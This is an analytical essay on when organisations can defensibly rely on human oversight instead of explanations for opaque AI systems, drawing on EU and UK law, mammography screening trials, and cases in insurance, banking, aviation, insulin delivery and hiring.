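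Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it, called deployers, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions have to cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

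In both articles, interpretation is a means to proper use and oversight. Neither requires a reason for every output. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what overseers might take into account. A developer could therefore argue that an opaque system complies if its instructions clearly describe when it fails and overseers can act on them. In Faas and colleagues' experiment, the people who checked an AI's grading also wanted this kind of information.

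Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a system listed in Annex III, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They don't have to show that anyone made a mistake. The right also covers decisions that a human made with the system's help, so a deployer can't avoid it by adding a human overseer.

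*EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that deployers, not developers, answer these requests for explanation. Developers must give deployers the necessary information in the instructions under Article 13, so the same document serves both overseers and affected people.

The law is unsettled on how much a deployer has to explain. If an official had independent reasons for refusing the translator, those reasons are the main elements of the decision and the model can stay opaque. If the official just followed the prediction, then "the model predicted a high income" is an accurate account of the decision, but the translator can't do much with it. According to the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Citing the prediction alone would probably not meet that standard.

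The right also has gaps. It doesn't let people have a decision changed, so the translator would still need an ordinary appeal. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, or to systems that are high-risk only because they are regulated products. If a haemorrhage tool missed a patient's bleed, the patient would probably have no claim under this right unless a court counted the tool among the emergency triage systems in Annex III.

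### Rights with a starting date

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Articles 13 and 14 will apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The amendments did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter and follows the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. People therefore already have this right, but it may be of little use for now. Article 6, the rule that makes a system in Annex III high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A deployer could argue that no such system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so there is nothing to explain. An applicant could reply that Annex III is in force and identifies the systems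 well enough. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not settled the question. Even if the applicant is right, developers don't yet have to supply the information in Article 13, and deployers don't yet have to tell people when they use such a system.

Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules take effect, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this also exempts a bank from the duty to explain if it keeps using an unchanged credit-scoring system. According to the preamble to the amendments, developers can go on selling copies of an unchanged system if at least one copy was lawfully on the market before the rules take effect. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged, so the translator's housing office would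 face a deadline that the bank does not.

Guidance from the European Commission could clear up some of this. In *AI Act*, the lawyer Kowalski (2026) advised companies in August to study the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, including Articles 13 and 14, but Article 86 is not on the Act's list of subjects for guidelines.

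The amendments did strengthen regulators' power to demand explanations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, can now order the companies behind those systems to explain them and can question their staff. If a company refuses, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. This supports accountability, but penalties can't produce an explanation if the company itself doesn't have one.

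### Data protection law and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains older and better tested rights. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the organisation generally has to let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

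The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines under which an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The guidelines require the involvement of someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding Article 22. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally makes the decision.

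In February 2025, the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The Court held that people in this position have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from their personal data to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result might be.

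Austrian law had generally excluded access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected this rule. A company that objects to disclosure on these grounds has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case.

For someone like the translator, the ruling supports the counterfactual approach, provided that the decision counts as automated. It also suggests that accuracy figures alone would not satisfy the GDPR, since they don't show how the system used a particular person's data. The Court linked the explanation to the rights to express a view and contest the decision, so it treats explanation as a way to give the applicant power, much as Vredenburgh does. An organisation can't meet the duty to explain if it can't find out how its system used someone's data, even if it can easily switch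 the system off.

Real human control can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which removes the applicant's strongest claim to an explanation under that law. For example, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes recruiters who use AI tools but decide themselves whether each candidate goes forward. It considers this meaningful human involvement, so the special rules on automated decisions do not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act would fill much of this gap for the systems it covers. The Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that negotiations were still going on.

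### The British committee on humans in the loop

The UK is outside the EU and has no general AI law. After more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that existing law does not protect people well enough. It heard, for example, about AI systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

The committee's report finds that, for automated decisions, "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful human involvement. According to Crick's summary in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the report's proposed test is whether a reviewer is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government who was writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission, practical power and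 enough time to act on that view.

The two halves of the committee's test can conflict. An explanation of the output may make a reviewer feel better informed but leave them less independent. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people given such an explanation missed more errors. Giving reviewers more evidence about the applicant doesn't have this drawback. Crick also cites Green (2022), who reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that they often assume abilities that, according to research, people don't reliably have.

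The committee considers affected people separately from reviewers. It says that opacity and people's ignorance that AI is being used on them threaten their right to an effective remedy. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee recommends a duty to state when AI is in use and to give a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". This is weaker than Article 86 because it covers the purpose of the system, not the main elements of a decision. The translator would learn that a model had predicted her income, but not why the prediction was so high.

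The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), also calls for stronger data protection rules on automated decisions. None of these recommendations is law. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

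### Which duties can control meet?

The power to intervene is enough to meet only a few of the duties in EU law. The table is one interpretation of the texts and rulings above, and courts may disagree with its middle rows.

| Duty | Is the power to intervene enough? |
|---|---|
| Let overseers reverse an output or stop the system (AI Act, Article 14) | Yes |
| Let overseers understand the system's limits and interpret its output (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | No, but knowing when the system fails may replace reasons for each output |
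| Offer human intervention in an automated decision (GDPR, Article 22) | Largely, if the reviewer is competent and knows the facts of the case |
| Let the person contest an automated decision (GDPR, Article 22) | Only in part, since the person has to know what to object to |
| Explain how an automated decision used someone's data (GDPR, Article 15) | No |
| Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | No |

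An organisation that owes people an explanation can sometimes still use an opaque system. Buijsman gives an example from Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in which a health insurer's AI system scores each claim. The insurer automatically pays claims with a high enough score and checks some of them afterwards. An employee evaluates every other claim without AI assistance and approves many of them. The employee who rejects a claim can explain why, and people whose claims succeed have nothing to contest. In another of Buijsman's examples, an AI system suggests which tests would help doctors decide whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctors can then use the test results to explain their diagnosis, without mentioning the AI.

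In the insurer's arrangement, a person makes every unfavourable decision. But when an employer has staff read only the applications that an AI system ranks highly, the system alone rejects everyone else. The ICO says human involvement must cover every candidate, "not just those who score highly".

The insurer's employees still know that a claim has reached them because the system did not approve it, and they may read it with more suspicion. The insurer presents these claims as complicated cases that need human attention, which may reduce that suspicion. If the system also sends one group's claims to staff more often, that group will wait longer and face more scrutiny, and the company may be unable to tell them why.

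## When is it defensible to put explanation second?

If an insurer's staff make every unfavourable decision themselves, they can explain those decisions to customers. Even then, the insurer can safely leave its AI system unexplained only if something else serves the purpose that explanations would otherwise serve.

An organisation can defend putting explanation second only if it has a replacement for each of five uses of explanation. Explanations can help overseers make better decisions, notice errors in time and judge doubtful outputs. They can also give the people affected a reason for the decision and help engineers repair the system.

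| Use of an explanation | What has to replace it | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Better decisions overall | Good measured results for the person and the system together, in conditions like those of use | Experiments and trials |
| Noticing errors in time | Errors that show quickly and that someone can reverse | Argument, with past failures as examples |
| Judging a doubtful output | Overseers with the authority, time and other cues to act | Experiments and past failures |
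| Fair treatment of affected people | Someone who can still give them reasons | Moral and legal argument |
| Repairing the system | Records that let engineers look for an explanation later | Argument and engineering practice |

Like Robbins's demand for explanations, the conditions matter only where a wrong output can do harm.

### Results measured in use

The evidence is strongest for measuring the person and the system together. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters were less accurate than the better of the two imperfect AIs, so an employer can't infer its own results from a vendor's accuracy figure.

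The test also has to resemble the real work. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of an AI system on women who came for routine screening at a Stockholm hospital. The researchers left out women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software for them. They had used mammograms from 2012 to 2015 to set the score at which the AI flags an image, aiming to detect 2% more cancers, and the gain in the trial was larger. But a threshold set on old data could also turn out too strict, and the researchers think hospitals may have to readjust it repeatedly. They also note that no quality assurance protocol existed for detecting changes in the data that make the AI less accurate.

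Old measurements can falsely reassure people when the situation becomes unfamiliar, as may have happened to the physicians in the heart-sound trial. An organisation that relies on measurement therefore has to keep measuring. It also has to decide in advance when to suspend the system until someone has tested it again, for example after a change of scanner or the arrival of a new group of patients.

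Measurement is also a poor way to rule out rare disasters. If a system makes no serious errors in *n* representative cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A trial of 3,000 cases with no serious errors is therefore compatible with a true rate of one per 1,000. At that rate, a hospital with 50,000 cases a year could face 50 serious errors annually, even though the trial found none.

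### Quick and reversible errors

Overseers can manage with little understanding of a system if its mistakes soon become obvious and are reversible. Suppose a system makes 200 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong for the same reason. The error will have affected four people if somebody notices it after two days, and 1,460 if nobody notices it for two years.

Some harms take time to appear, such as a cancer missed at screening that causes symptoms a year later. Others stay hidden from the people who could correct them. An employer can see how well its new staff do their jobs, but it never learns how rejected applicants would have done.

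An unexplained system can be defensible even when its harm appears slowly, if researchers have waited long enough to count that harm. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted the cancers that screening had missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds, or within two years of the last one, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its standard of ruling out a 20% increase. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) without raising more false alarms.

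The condition should therefore also require that errors show quickly or that the measured results include those that take longer to appear. Harms that stay hidden are harder to deal with, because waiting doesn't reveal them and the organisation has to look for them.

### Overseers who can act

Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring suffers when cues arrive late or are scattered across several systems. The most useful cues come from outside the AI system. A patient's symptoms don't depend on the tool, whereas a heat map can repeat the tool's mistake in another form. In the experiment on articles about threatened animals, people caught far more errors with the source than with a model's explanation, which fits this view.

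Overseers without authority or time can become scapegoats. Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the overseer absorbs the blame and protects the organisation and the developer, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Gaube and colleagues describe such oversight as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

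Explanations can make it easier to scapegoat the overseer. If the screen displayed the system's reasons, the organisation can argue that the overseer should have seen the mistake, even if the overseer had only 15 seconds to read them. Asking whether anyone has ever used the power to stop the system, and what happened to them afterwards, is more revealing than asking whether the system displays its reasons.

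### Reasons for the people affected

No trial could show that this condition is unnecessary, because it is based on what people are owed, not on how many errors they suffer. Buijsman cites a medical version of the argument from Chan (2023), who argues that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment.

The reasons given to an applicant need not explain how the AI works, but someone must have checked that they support the decision. If staff accept an unexplained score and then write a plausible reason for it, the applicant can refute that reason and be refused again for a different one.

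### Records for a later explanation

An organisation can stop a faulty system without knowing the cause, but it may then build the wrong safeguard. Suppose a tool for detecting haemorrhages begins to miss them, mostly in patients who have had surgery, and the hospital stops using it for those patients. If the cause is a new scanner that the hospital uses mainly for check-ups after surgery, misses will fall and the safeguard will seem to work, but the tool will keep missing bleeds in other patients scanned on that machine.

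A record of which scanner produced each image would let engineers discover this. Useful records also include the model version, its inputs and outputs, and what the overseer saw and did. For air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues also want tools that replay incidents. Records don't guarantee an explanation, but without them engineers may be unable even to reproduce the failure.

### Buijsman's proposal

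Buijsman suggests meeting several of these conditions at once by avoiding opaque AI systems whose output has the same or nearly the same content as the final decision. If a program outputs "sepsis", a doctor can only agree or disagree, and people often make that choice badly. If the program contributes something else, the doctor still has to work out the diagnosis and can explain it. Buijsman considers this a strong reason to look for other roles for opaque AI, but he does not propose banning it from important decisions. He supports his suggestion with three cases, though the details of each are more complicated than his summaries.

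His medical case is a tool that suggests tests for sepsis. Sepsis can kill within hours, but a blood culture, the standard test, takes at least eight hours. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) interviewed six clinicians whose hospital used a program that raises an alert when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. The clinicians considered it useless or even a competitor. The researchers then built SepsisLab, which recommends the missing laboratory tests that would most reduce uncertainty about a patient.

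SepsisLab displays the patient's current and future risk of sepsis, with a range of uncertainty, although Buijsman says the tool does not directly predict that risk. A doctor may read the test results with the risk estimate in mind and then cite only the tests when explaining the diagnosis. The developers could hide the estimate, which would bring the tool closer to Buijsman's description. But the evaluation consisted of six clinicians trying a prototype, so it doesn't show which version would be better for patients.

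The Stockholm mammography trial offers much better evidence. Normally, two radiologists at the hospital read each mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for further examination. During the trial, an AI system was a third independent reader, so Dembrower and colleagues could work out what each combination of readers would have found among the same 55,581 women.

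| First readers | Mammograms flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. They also flagged 21% more mammograms, but the discussions filtered out most of the extra ones, and 4% fewer women had to come back. Lunit, which makes the software, helped fund the trial. The hospital has used AI in routine screening since June 2023 (Karolinska Institutet, 2023).

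Buijsman is right that the radiologists made their first readings without seeing the AI's. The decision to recall a woman was less independent, because the radiologists in the discussion saw the AI's score and the areas it had marked. They don't seem to have deferred to it. Subtracting one row of the table from another shows that the AI alone had flagged 1,898 women, and that the radiologists recalled 87 of them, or about 5%. They recalled 40% of the women at least one radiologist had flagged.

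Of those 87 women, 19 (22%) had cancer, compared with 15% of the other women recalled. This suggests that the radiologists required stronger evidence to recall a woman flagged only by the AI than one flagged by a colleague. Dembrower and colleagues think that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing made the radiologists less inclined to recall. Some of the women they did not recall may also have had cancer, but the trial could not establish this, since doctors took biopsies only from women whose findings still looked suspicious after further examination.

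This also limits what the trial shows about routine use. Once AI replaces one of the radiologists, the people in the discussion know of only one colleague who saw nothing. They may then take the AI's flags more seriously, find more cancers and recall more healthy women.

In the insurance case, software pays claims that score highly and staff decide the rest. The case is based on New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, a public scheme that covers injuries regardless of who was at fault. The scheme received about two million claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. In 2018 it was preparing to let software approve simple claims, such as for stitching a cut, and pass anything incomplete, unusual or low-scoring to staff. The software could not reject a claim. It could delay one by sending it to staff, or pay one that staff would have refused, but both mistakes do far less harm to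 an injured person than a wrongful refusal.

### Who chooses what people see?

An AI system that never makes the final decision can still shape it by selecting what people look at. A doctor who orders only the tests that a program suggests won't see what other tests would have shown. Buijsman's proposal also assumes that doctors stay skilled at choosing tests, which they may not if a program always chooses for them.

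In the Stockholm trial, the second radiologist was the only reader to flag eight of the 269 cancers. If the AI had replaced that radiologist, those eight women would have received a letter saying that nothing was wrong, while 19 women whose cancers only the AI had flagged would have got a diagnosis. The population would have been better off overall, but the eight women would have had no way of knowing that replacing the radiologist had affected them.

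Routing can also make staff more suspicious of the claims that reach them, and it can greatly change what they see. Suppose the New Zealand software approves 90% of all claims. If staff refused 4% of claims before, and all of these are now among the 10% that reach them, their refusal rate will rise from 4% to 40%.

These effects don't defeat the proposal, but they show that separating the AI from the decision is no substitute for measuring the results. The MASAI trial makes the same point from the other side, because its design ignored the separation. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes how the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10. The AI also helped the radiologists to detect suspicious areas. It therefore influenced both how much attention a mammogram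 received and where the radiologists looked, and screening still found a larger share of the cancers. (The 12% in the headline could easily be due to chance.)

Separation is safest when the outcome that nobody reviews is harmless to the person concerned, as an automatic payment usually is. An automatic "nothing found" or "not shortlisted" can harm them, so an organisation that lets software produce such outcomes needs people to examine a random sample of them.

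### Financial and aviation supervisors

Banks would like to use opaque models to estimate risks, and their supervisors have to decide how much explanation to demand. The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors, concludes in *Managing explanations* (2025) that supervisors may have to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that banks assess and manage the risks. Where models determine how much capital a bank must hold, it suggests restricting their use to certain kinds of risk or setting an output floor.

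A capital floor works even if nobody understands the bank's model. Suppose a bank would have to hold €100 million in capital under the standard method, and the floor is 70% of that amount. The bank then has to hold at least €70 million, even if its own model calculates €40 million. The floor limits the damage from a model that is far too optimistic, but it does not reveal that the model is wrong or help a customer who would be denied a loan based on the same model.

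The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system, published a consultation report on AI in June 2026. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists explainability, performance management and human oversight among the report's 12 recommended practices. The FSB gives each its own chapter, so it does not treat oversight as a replacement for explanation. According to FStech's *FSB urges financial institutions to impose strict controls on AI deployment*, firms should also assess how explainable their models are and whether "traditional" AI could do the work of an agent.

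The law firm Freshfields counts six forms of human oversight in the FSB's report, ranging from approval of every decision to general command. They include kill switches and ways to contest an output, which correspond to the conditions about overseers and affected people. The report also describes firms that require a person's approval before AI agents deal with external systems.

Having a person check each output seems to be losing favour. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that British supervisors discussed validation and explainability with risk managers from 21 firms in October 2025. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* that by February 2026, industry participants were saying the usual methods of validation and control were under strain. According to Alexander (2026) in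 *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, officials from the Bank of England and the FSB suggested in May that checking individual outputs is inadequate and that firms should keep responsibility for the whole process.

This makes sense because people often miss errors in single outputs, but it could also move the blame for failures upwards to senior managers. A manager who can neither understand nor stop a process is no better placed to answer for it than a clerk whose stop button doesn't work.

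In its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations for pilots and controllers during operations from those for engineers and investigators before and after operations. EASA also accepts that developers may be unable to explain the "black box" well enough, in which case they must reduce the remaining risk in other ways, for example by monitoring the system's output and switching to a conventional backup.

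Air traffic control already works in a similar way, according to Gaube and colleagues. Changes to a system often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. Many organisations also have a basic backup with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely if the main system fails. Engineers can use the logs to investigate once the aircraft are on the ground.

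### Automated insulin delivery and hiring

Two of Gaube and colleagues' use cases show how the conditions can lead to different verdicts. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures the user's glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the background dose from a pump, even while the user sleeps. The user enters meals and decides on the additional doses for them. Too much insulin can cause seizures or loss of consciousness, and too little can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, which is also life-threatening.

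Users of automated insulin pumps can often catch a bad dose without knowing why the algorithm chose it. The display shows their glucose trend several times an hour. Shakiness or sweating can warn them independently of the device, and a finger-prick test can show whether the sensor is wrong. They can then change the dose or suspend the pump, and taking sugar in time will correct low glucose.

In the hiring case, applicants record video answers to interview questions. One program transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person from 0 to 100. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite but can ignore them. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower the score.

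The manager has enough authority but too little time, since watching ten-minute recordings from 500 applicants would take 83 hours. Gaube and colleagues list the large number of applicants as a risk to oversight. They also found that when two people were both officially overseers, neither might take responsibility.

The safeguards also depend on knowing the cause. A tool warns the manager about bad sound and faulty transcripts, which helps if transcription is the problem. But if the scoring program has learned a prejudice from the earlier applicants, it can mark someone down on a perfect transcript without triggering a warning. Technicians compare the scores of different groups and can stop the program if they find a gap, but they can't tell whether better microphones would close the gap until they find its cause.

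| Condition | Insulin delivery | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Results measured in use | The time that glucose stays in the target range reflects both user and algorithm | Later job performance is known only for the people hired |
| Quick and reversible errors | Often visible within hours, less reliably at night | Wrong rejections stay hidden, and the job goes to someone else |
| Overseers who can act | Symptoms, a separate test and an off switch | Authority to ignore the score, but little time to find out when to |
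| Reasons for affected people | Users see their own readings and can ask their clinician | The manager has reasons only after watching the recording |
| Records | Detailed, but often without exercise or illness | Recordings and transcripts, if the employer keeps them |

Putting explanation second is therefore defensible when a capable adult uses an insulin system that has done well in trials, but not in the hiring system as described. The insulin system can do graver harm, so the verdict doesn't depend on the stakes alone. The cases differ because insulin users get fast evidence from outside the algorithm, and the person it would hurt can stop it. In hiring, the applicants suffer the errors, and the manager may never find out about them.

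The conditions for putting explanation second hold less well for insulin users who are asleep, for young children whose parents have to recognise the symptoms, and for users who have stopped responding to alarms. Explanation also matters more at the clinic, where staff review the data about four times a year and change the settings. If the log doesn't show that a patient's low readings followed exercise, a clinician may reduce the insulin every day and leave the patient with too little on most days.

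Without explaining any scores, the employer could estimate how many good applicants the program rejects by interviewing a random sample of those with low scores. If it interviewed 20 out of 450 and found four suitable, it would know that the program gives low scores to some suitable people. The best estimate would be 90 suitable people among the 450, though with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 195.

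It could also follow Buijsman's proposal and switch off the scoring program but keep the transcripts. A transcript contains no judgement of anyone's suitability, and a manager who has read it can explain a rejection and check a garbled passage against the recording. Reading 500 ten-minute transcripts would take about 52 hours, which is less than watching the recordings but far more than sorting a list of scores, and saving time was probably the reason for buying the system.
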